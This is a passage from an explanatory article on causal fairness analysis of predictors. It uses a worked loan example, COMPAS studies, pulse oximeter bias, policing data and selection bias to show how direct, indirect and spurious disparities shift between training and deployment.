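| Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income below $50,000 a year | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The three diabetes effects add up to a gap of only 3.2 points. Minority respondents had a higher risk along the direct and indirect paths, but they were also younger, which offset much of the difference.

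Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators are in the graph. For income, these were education, hours worked and type of employer. If women and men who match on all three work in different occupations, the resulting difference in pay is part of the direct effect of 10.4 points. Adding occupation to the mediators would move that difference to the indirect effect.

### Assumptions about unobserved causes

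All these estimators need some overlap between the groups, as Plečko and Bareinboim point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. If a district has applicants from x0 only, the records can't show what mediators its residents would have had in x1. An analyst can look for such gaps in the records, but can't check the assumption that the sets of variables share no hidden causes in the same way, because the records can look the same whether or not it is true.

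Suppose that verified records depend on an applicant's town, that members of x1 more often live in towns where employers pay cash, and that the loan file doesn't include the town. Group membership might then have no effect on anybody's record. The shares with a record would still be 70% and 50%, so the analyst would calculate an indirect effect of −0.06, but the true indirect effect would be zero and the −0.06 would be spurious.

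The direct effect would still be −0.07, because the lender gets it by rescoring actual files. The way applicants get into the file can also make unobserved causes dependent on one another.

More records do not solve the problem. Rho and colleagues generated 50,000 records from a model without hidden common causes and gave them to an algorithm that infers causal diagrams from data. Even with some background knowledge, the algorithm couldn't rule out hidden common causes.

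Two analyses of COMPAS show how much the estimated effects of race depend on the causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* uses a graph with an arrow from race to the score and reports a statistically significant direct effect of race. Rho and colleagues used a discovery algorithm and background knowledge to arrive at a diagram with no causal path from race to the score. This made the direct and indirect effects zero before they estimated anything, so the spurious effect had to account for the whole gap of 25 percentage points. The two teams also defined the groups and variables differently, but better estimators could not determine whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

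### Tests that change only the attribute

In an audit study, researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race or sex, such as the name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says such studies are widely regarded as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. The equivalent test for a predictor is to change the attribute in each record and recompute the score.

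This test holds the mediators fixed, so it measures only the direct effect. Changing x0 to x1 in the files of group x0 lowers their average score by 0.07. Changing x1 to x0 in the files of group x1 raises their average score by only 0.05, because fewer of those applicants have a verified record. If the lender stops giving the attribute to the predictor and scores everybody by the rule for x0, changing the attribute in a file no longer changes any applicant's score, but the groups' averages still differ by 0.08.

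*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) discusses whether a man with a 60% chance of receiving a loan would have had the same chance if he had been a woman. Changing only the gender in his record doesn't answer this, because gender affects job opportunities, so as a woman he would probably have had a different income.

The test can even favor the wrong predictor. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that sees each driver's race and whether the car is red. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a linear model, a predictor that uses both race and color corrects for that group's preference, so its prediction depends only on aggressiveness. A predictor that uses color alone overcharges members of that race. An auditor who changes race but not color would see only the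 first predictor's output change, and so would object to the fair predictor and pass the unfair one.

### From scores to decisions

If the lender turns scores into decisions with a cutoff of 0.5, it approves everyone with a verified record, since they score 0.8 or 0.7, and nobody else. The 0.1 penalty no longer matters, so the direct effect falls to zero. Approval now depends entirely on the record, which 70% of x0 and 50% of x1 have, so the indirect effect and the total are both −0.20. Other cutoffs give other results:

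| What the lender compares | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Approvals, cutoff below 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals, cutoff between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Approvals, cutoff between 0.7 and 0.8 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |

A lender who raised the cutoff from 0.65 to 0.75 would change the disparity from purely indirect to purely direct, even with the same predictor and applicants.

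To measure what the cutoff adds, Plečko and Bareinboim define the *margin complement*, which is the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. An applicant who scores 0.7 and gets approved has a margin complement of 0.3, and one who scores 0.4 and gets rejected has −0.4. Along each path, the effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement. With the cutoff at 0.5, the loan example gives:

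Direct: −0.07 + 0.07 = 0

Indirect: −0.06 − 0.14 = −0.20

The method was applied to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, in a scenario where patients stay in the most acute unit if their predicted risk is in the top half. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to stay there, while the indirect and spurious effects favored Black patients. The cutoff increased all three effects.

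These contributions also matter legally. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish a weak version of business necessity, in which the cutoff must not add anything to the effect along a path that counts as a necessity, from a strong version, which allows any contribution from the cutoff. If using verified income were a business necessity in the weak sense, the lender would have to eliminate the extra −0.14.

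The most accurate score possible is E[Y | x, z, w], the average outcome among people with the same features. Under the standard fairness model, the average effects on this score match those on the outcome, because the identification formula depends on the outcome only through this average. If the loan scores were exact probabilities of repayment, 68% of group x0 and 55% of group x1 would repay, and the direct and indirect effects on repayment would be −0.07 and −0.06. Any further disparity in approvals would come from the cutoff. An exact score isn't necessarily fair, because it reproduces whatever unfairness led to the different repayment rates.

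### Individual counterfactual fairness

Average effects do not show how a particular applicant would have fared in the other group. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor *counterfactually fair* if a person's predictions would have the same distribution had their sensitive attribute been different. For a person with features x, z and w, and for every possible prediction ŷ, this means:

P(Ŷ(x1) = ŷ | x, z, w) = P(Ŷ(x0) = ŷ | x, z, w)

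This definition lets the mediators change with the attribute and holds fixed only what the attribute does not affect. A test that changes only the attribute would hold the mediators fixed too. The calculation infers the person's unobserved causes from their record, sets the attribute to the other value, and then runs the model forward to a new prediction.

An applicant in x0 with a verified record scores 0.8. In the loan model, the record implies that U_W is below 0.7. Members of x1 have a record only if U_W is below 0.5, so the same applicant would have had a record in x1 with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The applicant's expected score in x1 would be 0.61.

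The lender can't test the 71%, because the group shares don't show how a person's actual record relates to the hypothetical one. If group membership is independent of U_W, between 20% and 50% of applicants would have a record whichever group they were in. The chance that this applicant would keep the record is therefore between 29% and 71%, and the average score in x1 is between 0.49 and 0.61. The whole range is well below 0.8, so the predictor fails the definition under every model that fits the data, but the size of the difference is uncertain. For a member of x1 without a record, the corresponding range is 0.56 to 0.8, whose ends are the values under the two mechanisms compared earlier.

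An experiment could not settle such questions either. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a predictor that outputs how many standard deviations a person's measurement is above or below their own group's average. If the measurements are normally distributed in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether someone two standard deviations above their group's average would also have been two above in the other group depends on the correlation between the measurements they would have had in each group. If the correlation is 1, they would have been, but if it is 0.5, we should expect them to be only one standard deviation above the average. Both correlations fit the same data, even if researchers could assign people to groups at random.

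Additional assumptions can narrow the answers. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, assume a single continuous mediator that always rises or always falls with its noise. A person would then either keep their rank in the other group or have it reversed. Their method trains several models of the counterfactual mediator and penalizes the predictor using whichever makes it look least fair. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, hold only a person's underlying ability fixed and redraw the other noise. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity among people of equal ability, which an analyst can check if the recorded features determine ability exactly.

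A predictor can avoid the problem by using only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that this is enough for counterfactual fairness. In the loan example, this restriction would leave the lender with no recorded features to use.

### Bounds from many models

To find the range of answers that the data allow, Rho and colleagues first use an algorithm to find the causal diagrams compatible with the records, then discard those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining diagram, they draw possible models at random. In each round, they guess every person's unobserved causes from that person's record and the current model, then redraw the model to match those guesses.

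Unobserved causes could take infinitely many values, but the authors prove that a finite number is enough to reproduce both the data and the counterfactual quantity. When hidden causes link four yes-or-no variables, 17 values suffice. In the simulation with 50,000 records, the 95% intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

For COMPAS, the authors discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000 and reported the middle 95% of the results. They counted a score above 5 on the 10-point scale as high. The table shows how much more likely a woman would have been to receive a high score had she been a man, in percentage points:

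| Prior offenses | Charge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Misdemeanor | 7.9 to 47.4 |
| Two or fewer | Felony | −6.3 to 31.0 |
| More than two | Misdemeanor | −35.6 to 6.6 |
| More than two | Felony | −40.8 to −2.0 |

The first and last intervals exclude zero, but they have opposite signs. An average over all women could hide this.

For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offenses, being over 30 would have raised the probability of a high score by 2.9 to 36.7 percentage points if the charge was a misdemeanor, and by 1.2 to 25.4 points if it was a felony. Yet overall, defendants over 30 received high scores 20 percentage points less often than those under 30. For defendants under 30 with fewer prior offenses, the sampling did not converge well enough to estimate the effect.

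For race, the chosen diagram again made the individual effect exactly zero, so COMPAS passed the counterfactual fairness test despite the 25-point gap between African-American and other defendants. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect of this size should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score.

These intervals include uncertainty from the finite sample and from the many models that fit the same data. More records reduce only the sampling uncertainty. The intervals also leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, so an auditor who wants the worst case should look at the smallest and largest results instead.

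### Can race or sex vary alone?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects to measuring discrimination as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person. On this view, discrimination is a moral concept as well as a descriptive one, so to identify it we need an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a theory of what fair treatment requires, given what those categories are.

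Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) similarly argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. In the loan example, irregular cash work might be part of what it means to belong to group x1 in that society. The arrow from X to W would then be a mistake, because something can't cause a part of itself.

Researchers often avoid the problem by studying perceived race, which an experimenter can change by altering the name on an application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference, but question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

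Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, accept part of the criticism but keep the counterfactual approach. They focus on the *comparator*, the real or imagined person whose treatment is compared with that of someone who claims discrimination. In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, a mother, because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and is denied tenure, so a comparison with him suggests no discrimination. Vincent has 18 papers and receives tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, Vincent may be the better comparator. Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike a *ceteris paribus* comparator (all else equal) and Vincent a *mutatis mutandis* comparator (with the appropriate adjustments).

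They tested both methods on data from 21,790 law school applicants, using a hypothetical admission rule based only on college grades and an admission test. For each non-white applicant, the all-else-equal method compared the rejection rates of the 50 most similar non-white applicants and the 50 most similar white ones. It flagged 61 possible cases of racial discrimination. The adjusted method first estimated what the applicant's grades and test score would have been had they been white, then looked for white applicants similar to that profile, and flagged 337 cases. For gender, the counts were much closer (229 and 253) because the fitted model gave gender a much smaller effect on the test score.

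The admission rule ignored race, so two applicants with identical grades and test scores always got the same decision. The 61 cases arose only because the matches were not exact. The additional cases depend on the model's estimate of how race affects grades and test scores. Álvarez and Ruggieri consider the standard comparator useful for finding direct discrimination and do not claim that the adjusted one is always better.

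Their proposal addresses the complaint that tests hold too much fixed, but not the deeper objection that a person's race is not a cause separate from the rest of their life, since the adjustment requires a model in which race affects grades and test scores. The proposal also relies on the same untestable assumptions about individuals as counterfactual fairness.

The objection matters less for some of the lender's numbers than for others. The total of −0.13 compares two groups of actual applicants and involves no counterfactual. The direct effect of −0.07 is what happens when the lender changes an entry in a file and reruns the predictor, which anyone with access to the predictor can do. But to attribute the remaining −0.06 to an effect of group membership on income records, the lender must assume that it makes sense to ask what record the same person would have had in the other group.

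## When a mediator's mechanism changes for one group

In the loan example, applicants in group x1 are less likely to have a verified income record, but this difference alone does not make the test result unreliable. The result can fail if the process that produces the records changes before deployment, especially if it changes more for one group than the other.

### Ordinary mediation and changed mechanisms

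In ordinary mediation, the distribution of W differs between groups in the same setting. For example, P(w | x0) differs from P(w | x1) because people in x1 more often work for cash. When the mechanism changes, the distribution of W within a group differs between training and deployment, as when P^tr(w | x1) differs from P^dep(w | x1). A selection diagram shows ordinary mediation with an arrow from X to W and a changed mechanism with an arrow from S to W.

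The size of a difference between groups does not show whether it is changing. To find out, the lender needs the share of applicants in each group who have a record, both in the training data and in deployment. An audit of last year's files gives those shares for only one of the two settings.

The two situations are easy to confuse because "covariate shift" can describe both. Earlier, the term meant a change in features between training and test data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* also uses it for subgroups that have different features but the same relation between features and outcome. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, recommend stating which units may differ, such as people, subgroups or sites, and what varies between them. For the lender, the units are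 the two settings, and the way each group's income records are produced may vary between them.

### The change in total disparity

Let g(x, w) be the score that the frozen predictor gives to an applicant in group x with mediator value w. With no confounders, the total disparity in setting S is:

Total^S = Σ g(x1, w) · P^S(w | x1) − Σ g(x0, w) · P^S(w | x0)

Both sums run over the values of w. The scores are the same in both settings, so subtracting the training disparity from the deployment disparity gives:

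ΔTotal = Σ g(x1, w) · ΔP(w | x1) − Σ g(x0, w) · ΔP(w | x0)

Here ΔP(w | x) is P^dep(w | x) − P^tr(w | x). If there are confounders and their distribution within each group stays the same, the analyst does this calculation at each value of z and averages the results, weighting by P(z | x1) for the first sum and P(z | x0) for the second. In Plečko's Theorem 1, the whole change belongs to the mediator step.

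Within each group, the values of ΔP add up to zero, because probabilities add up to one in both settings. Only the amount that a verified record adds to the score therefore matters, which is 0.3 in x1 and 0.4 in x0. If q1 and q0 are the shares of each group with a record, the formula becomes:

ΔTotal = 0.3 · Δq1 − 0.4 · Δq0

The direct and indirect effects also depend only on these shares:

Direct = −0.1 · q0

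Indirect = 0.3 · (q1 − q0)

The lender can use the first of these three formulas before knowing the new shares. If neither share moves by more than 10 percentage points, the gap can change by at most 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, so it will lie between −0.20 and −0.06.

### Four changes to the loan example

The table shows the formulas' results for four possible deployment settings. The last column gives the gap in approval rates if the lender approves every applicant who scores above 0.5, which means everyone with a verified record.

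| Setting | Share with a record, x0 | Share with a record, x1 | Direct | Indirect | Total | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Fewer records in x1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| Fewer records in x0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Equal drop in both | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Unequal drops that cancel out | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.055 | −0.075 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

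Suppose the lender stops accepting payslips and instead checks a payroll database that leaves out small employers, where many members of x1 work. The share of x1 with a record falls from 50% to 30%, and nothing changes for x0. The indirect effect and the approval gap both double. The direct effect stays at −0.07 because it is an average over members of x0.

Now suppose a large employer of people in x0 closes and many of its workers turn to freelance jobs. Both groups then have the same share of records, and the indirect effect disappears. The direct effect also shrinks, from −0.07 to −0.05, because fewer members of x0 have a record. The lender has not changed the predictor, but an auditor who compared the direct effect in the two years might conclude that the lender had made the scoring rule less discriminatory.

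The gap is smaller because the average score in x0 has fallen from 0.68 to 0.60. The average in x1 is still 0.55, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that anybody in x1 is better off.

If both groups lose 20 percentage points, the indirect effect stays the same, but the total shrinks by 0.02 because a record is worth more to an applicant in x0. With a predictor that ignores the group, an equal drop would leave the total unchanged. For example, if the lender scored everybody by the rule for x0, the gap would be 0.4 × (q1 − q0), or −0.08 both before and after the drop.

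This only works if the drop is equal in percentage points. Suppose the payroll database misses one in five of the applicants the lender could previously verify in each group. The shares fall to 56% and 40%, and the gap under the group-blind rule shrinks from −0.08 to −0.064. The gap shrinks because x0 started with the larger share, so it loses 14 points while the other group loses 10.

**Unequal drops that cancel out.** Group x1 loses 20 points and x0 loses 15. Since 0.3 × 0.20 equals 0.4 × 0.15, the total effect stays at −0.13, while the direct effect shrinks by 0.015 and the indirect effect grows by the same amount. A lender who monitored only the average gap would miss that the approval gap had grown from 20 to 25 points.

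A change can affect only one group even if nobody treats the groups differently. In the loan model, people have a record if U_W is below 0.7 in x0 or below 0.5 in x1. Suppose the distribution of U_W changes in the same way for everybody, so that only 30% of people have values below 0.5, while 70% still have values below 0.7. The function f_W is unchanged, but the shares with a record are now 70% in x0 and 30% in x1, as in the payroll database example. Only the share in x1 falls, because its members need more favorable circumstances to get a record and those circumstances have become rarer.

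### Fair predictors that rely on recovered noise

A lender might hope to avoid these problems by building a counterfactually fair predictor. In one method, Loftus and colleagues consider a model in which the sensitive attribute and a background noise variable both affect a feature, the mediator. The analyst infers the noise from the feature and the attribute, then fits a predictor that uses only this inferred value. Any such predictor is counterfactually fair if the model is right.

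To see how this works, replace the yes-or-no record with the number of months of income that an applicant can document. Let U be the number of months they could document as a member of x0, and let U have the same distribution in both groups. In training, members of x1 can document two months fewer:

W = −2X + U

The predictor adds the two months back by using W + 2X, which equals U. An applicant in x1 with U = 9 has seven documented months, but the predictor counts nine, as it would if the applicant were in x0. On training data, this predictor is exactly counterfactually fair, and the average gap is zero.

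Now suppose the payroll database costs members of x1 another month:

W = −3X + U

The predictor still adds two months, so it uses:

W + 2X = U − X

The same applicant now has six documented months, and the predictor counts eight. It would count nine if the applicant were in x0. Every member of x1 is now counted one month lower than they would be in x0, so the average gap is also one month. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) measures violations of counterfactual fairness by the total effect of the sensitive attribute on the prediction. By that measure, the violation has gone from zero to one month.

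In training, the predictor had a direct effect of +2 months and an indirect effect of −2, which canceled. The direct effect is part of the predictor, so it stays at +2, but the new mechanism for W makes the indirect effect −3. In general, if the coefficient on X changes from a to b, the gap in the recovered quantity changes from zero to b − a.

A predictor that used W alone would have a gap of −2 months in training and −3 in deployment. The correction therefore removes the training gap but does not protect against the change, and it can do harm if circumstances improve. If members of x1 were only one month behind in deployment, the corrected predictor would put them a month ahead, while the uncorrected gap would shrink from two months to one.

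Another approach combines a person's actual prediction with the one they would have received in the other group. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that weights each prediction by the probability of its group. Suppose the groups are equally large and the prediction is W. In training, a person in x0 gets the average of U and U − 2, and a person in x1 gets the average of U − 2 and U. Both averages are U − 1, so the combined prediction is fair.

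In deployment, a person in x1 has U − 3 documented months. The old model calculates that they would have had U − 1 in x0, so their average is U − 2. A person in x0 still has an average of U − 1, so the one-month gap returns. Weighting the two values unequally gives the same gap, because the error comes from using the training mechanism to calculate what each person would have had in the other group.

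A predictor that uses only features unaffected by the sensitive attribute would not have this problem, since it does not depend on f_W. It would stay counterfactually fair unless the attribute began to affect one of those features.

### Features that records capture differently by group

To separate changes in people's circumstances from changes in how someone records them, let T be the underlying fact and W the record of it. Then:

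P(w | x) = Σ P(w | t, x) · P(t | x)

The sum is over the values t of the underlying fact. Suppose 80% of each group has a steady income, and only these people can get a verified record. In the training data, 70% of x0 and 50% of x1 have a record, so the lender can verify 87.5% of steady earners in x0 but only 62.5% in x1. If the new database lowers the rate for steady earners in x1 to 37.5%, the share of x1 with a record falls to 30%, even though nobody's income has changed.

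Researchers have measured P(w | t, x) in medicine and policing by comparing the records of people from different groups whose underlying facts are the same. If the records differ between groups in one setting, recording depends on the group. This dependence is ordinary mediation if it stays the same in deployment. Researchers can only tell whether it changes by comparing settings or recording methods.

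### Pulse oximeter readings

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through part of the body, usually a finger. Melanin absorbs some of the light, which can make readings too high for people with dark skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service supplied for home use during the Covid-19 pandemic.

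The study included 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units. Staff took oximeter readings immediately before drawing arterial blood, then measured the blood's actual oxygen saturation, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a stand-in.

At the same actual saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin, depending on the oximeter model. Such small differences matter a great deal when a decision depends on a cutoff. Home users were advised to seek medical help at readings of 94% or below. When the actual saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The difference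 between the two skin tones ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points across the five models. False alarms were less common for darker skin.

Within each model, this is a difference between groups, but comparing the models also shows what a change in recording method could do. If a health service switched from the model with the smallest gap to the one with the largest, the gap in missed cases would grow by 30 percentage points, with the same patients and cutoff. The researchers initially allocated two models to each hospital at random, so differences between hospitals are less likely to explain the result.

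Moving the same device from a hospital to a home might also change the gap. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, and other research has found that this worsens the bias for dark skin. The study took place entirely in intensive care, so it can't show how large the gap is at home.

A buyer might not notice these differences in a device's published accuracy. The current international standard uses a single measure that combines systematic and random error. Martin and colleagues found no clear and consistent pattern in that measure across skin tones, because random error dominated it. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance from January 2025 includes criteria for skin tone, but would accept a variation in bias of 1.5 percentage points, which is at the upper end of what the study found.

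*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research led by Ali Azarbarzin on sleep studies from two American cohorts. A breathing disturbance often counts towards the severity of sleep apnea only if it coincides with a measured drop in blood oxygen. The share of disturbances that met a 4% criterion for this drop was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring the same people by heart rate showed no comparable difference.

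Similar results in the two cohorts suggest that this difference between groups is fairly stable across study populations. But a clinic that switched from heart-rate scoring to oxygen scoring would probably introduce a gap between Black and white patients that its earlier records did not show.

Biased readings can also affect care. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Research Highlights How Racial Bias in Pulse Oximeters Affects Black Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 3.5 million visits between 2014 and 2018 to more than 100 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration. Black patients received significantly less follow-up care than white patients with the same readings. Earlier research had found that Black inpatients had lower actual oxygen levels than white inpatients with the same readings. The reported difference between groups does not show whether the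 bias changed between hospitals or over time.

In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared two settings more directly. They analyzed 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston. Their measure compares the expected treatment of Black patients with what it would have been if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern for white patients and all their other measurements had stayed as they were.

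Along this path, race lowered the rate of invasive ventilation by only 0.21 percentage points in the national data and 0.46 in Boston. It had a larger effect on how long patients stayed on a ventilator, adding 2.3 hours for Black patients in the national data (95% interval 2.2 to 2.5) and 7.4 hours in Boston (6.9 to 7.9).

This difference between settings doesn't prove that the oximeters behaved differently. Doctors in Boston may have responded differently to the same readings, which would be a change in the outcome mechanism. The patients also differed in how ill they were before admission. The oxygen measurements in the analysis included actual blood saturation as well as oximeter readings, so the effect may partly reflect real differences in patients' oxygen levels. Zhang and colleagues say that identifying the cause of the difference needs further investigation.

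### Police records

Police records depend on what people do and on whether officers notice and act on it. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using phone location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. More than 19 million location records showed how fast the drivers were going, whether or not police stopped them. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers traveling at the same speed.

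The commentary *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025) describes the research as an analysis of enforcement by the Florida Highway Patrol, so the result is a difference between groups under one police force.

An older study compared people who committed the same violent crime together. It covered more than 400,000 partnerships between 2003 and 2012, according to ScienceBlog's *Black offenders more likely to be arrested than white offenders*. When one partner was Black and the other white, the Black partner's odds of arrest were on average 3.1% higher. This is much smaller than the difference in speeding citations, but we can't conclude from the two figures that the mechanism changes between settings, because they concern different offenses and police decisions, and one compares odds while the other compares likelihoods.

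The speeding result suggests one way the mechanism could change. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the work, car insurance rates typically rise after a citation, and speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement. Suppose an insurer adds $300 for each citation and tests this rule where cameras cite 10% of drivers in every group. The average surcharge is $30 in every group, so the test shows no gap.

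The insurer then applies the rule where officers issue the citations. If officers cite 10% of white drivers and, as in Florida, are 24% to 33% more likely to cite minority drivers at the same speeds, the average surcharge for minority drivers is $37.20 to $39.90. The insurer's rule and everyone's driving are the same in both places, but minority drivers now pay $7.20 to $9.90 more on average than white drivers. The Florida study did not measure a switch from cameras to officers, so these amounts are only what its estimates would imply.

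Predictors that add up several entries from police records can magnify a change in policing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models risk scores that flag a person who has enough markers, such as prior arrests or pending charges. In the model, two groups have the same rate of the predicted outcome, and the markers are equally common among the people in each group who will have it. Heavier policing of one group adds markers for people in that group who won't have the outcome, which produces more false alarms.

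For example, suppose a score uses five independent markers and flags anyone with at least three. If each marker has a 20% chance of appearing for a person who will not reoffend, the score wrongly flags 5.8% of such people. If more intensive policing of one group raises that chance to 30%, the share wrongly flagged in that group almost triples to 16.3%, even though neither the scoring rule nor people's behavior has changed.

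Arrests can also be the outcome that a predictor learns to predict. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data differs by 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method, between otherwise similar Black and white people. It treats this as a strong indication, but not conclusive proof, of bias in the arrest data. Biased outcome records don't change a frozen predictor's scores, but a change in policing can also alter the prior offenses that COMPAS uses as an input.

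## When the training sample was selected

A disparity measured in training data can differ in deployment even when every function in the causal model stays the same. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment data leave out everyone it rejected. The same function may relate circumstances to repayment for both borrowers and rejected applicants, but the borrowers' circumstances are not typical of all applicants. If the lender then scores every applicant, it is using the predictor on a population that its data do not represent.

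Let I, for *inclusion*, be 1 if a person's record enters the data and 0 if not. Many papers write S for this, but here S is the setting indicator. By Bayes' rule, the noise distribution among people in the data is:

P(u | I = 1) = P(I = 1 | u) · P(u) / P(I = 1)

If inclusion in the training sample depends on the unobserved causes u, their distribution in the sample differs from P(u). Plečko's corollary then no longer applies, because it requires both the functions and the distribution of u to match between training and deployment. If inclusion depends on both u and the group, the two can become dependent in the sample even though they are independent in the population.

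### A repayment gap that selection creates

Suppose half of the applicants in each group are diligent about paying their bills, but nothing in their files shows it. In every group, a diligent applicant would repay with probability 0.9 and any other applicant with probability 0.5. If every applicant got a loan, 70% of each group would repay.

Past loan officers approved half the applicants in x0 without regard to diligence. They also approved half of those in x1, but questioned them more closely and so approved 80% of the diligent applicants and 20% of the others.

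| Group | Diligent share of all applicants | Diligent share of borrowers | Repayment among borrowers | Repayment if the rejected had borrowed | Repayment among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The data show a disparity of 0.12 in favor of x1 that does not exist in the full applicant population. An analyst who fitted a causal model without confounders or mediators would call this disparity a direct effect of group membership, although group membership is not part of the mechanism that determines repayment.

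*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) contrasts selection bias with confounding, which comes from a common cause. Selection creates an association because the data contain only people with a particular value of a common effect. Here, group and diligence both affect approval, so among borrowers, belonging to x1 is a sign of diligence.

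A predictor trained on these borrowers would score members of x0 at 0.70 and members of x1 at 0.82. It would give new applicants the same scores, so the gap in scores would be the same in deployment. But the score for new applicants in x1 would be 0.12 too high. The lender could not detect this error by comparing predictions with outcomes in its own data, because the two match there.

### Inclusion that depends on a mediator

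The gap in scores can also change if inclusion depends on the mediators. In the loan example with verified income records, suppose the training files cover only applicants with a record. Everyone in x0 then scores 0.8 and everyone in x1 scores 0.7, so the total disparity is −0.10, all of it direct. Among all applicants, the total disparity is −0.13, of which −0.06 is indirect.

The function for W is the same in both cases, but the training files contain only the values of U_W that produce a record, those below 0.7 in group x0 and below 0.5 in group x1. The noise had the same distribution in both groups before selection.

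The weaker condition for a frozen predictor, that P(w | x, z) and P(z | x) match, makes it possible to sort kinds of inclusion by the harm they do:

- Inclusion that depends only on the group changes neither term, so every average effect carries over.
- Inclusion that also depends on the confounders changes P(z | x), which the lender can correct by reweighting if it knows the mix of confounders among all applicants.
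- Inclusion that depends on the mediators, or on their unobserved causes, generally changes P(w | x, z).
- Inclusion that depends on repayment generally changes both terms, because people with some features repay more often than others.

### The case against independent noise

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that selection undermines *ignorability*, an assumption behind most causal work on fairness. Almost all the models they found in this literature assume that the noise variables are independent of one another and that the sensitive attribute shares no cause with any other variable. Together, these imply ignorability, which means that the mediators W(x) people would have as members of group x are independent of the group they actually belong to.

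In a randomized trial, ignorability holds because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. Without randomization, it is a much stronger claim. For sex and law school admissions, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, their college grades and admission test scores would have looked just like those of the women who did apply. It also means that all of these men would still have gone to college and taken the test, though in the 1950s most of them probably would not have.

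A second example concerns a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who reaches the applicant pool despite it is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. Under ignorability, the model compares this person with an average applicant who has no disability, so a predictor that is fair by the model's standard gives the applicant with the disability no credit for overcoming it.

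The formal argument grants ignorability where it is most plausible. Birth sex is close to random in the general population, so Fawkes and colleagues assume that the true model for that population has independent noise. They then prove that a model of this type can give the right counterfactuals for the people in a dataset if and only if W(x) is still independent of X among those people. They list three ways to defend that condition:

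1. The data cover the whole population, as a census does.
2. Inclusion does not depend on the attribute and the covariates in a way that links them, for instance because people enter at random.
3. Inclusion does depend on them, but the influences cancel out exactly.

The third would usually be a coincidence, and law school applicants satisfy neither of the first two.

When the loan files include only people with verified records, a model with independent noise would wrongly imply that every member of x0 would also have had a record in x1. In the loan model, only 71% would have.

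If a predictor is counterfactually fair according to such a model, the only guarantee is that it satisfies demographic parity in the data it was fitted to. The usual justification for estimating direct and indirect effects also fails, because it assumes independent noise.

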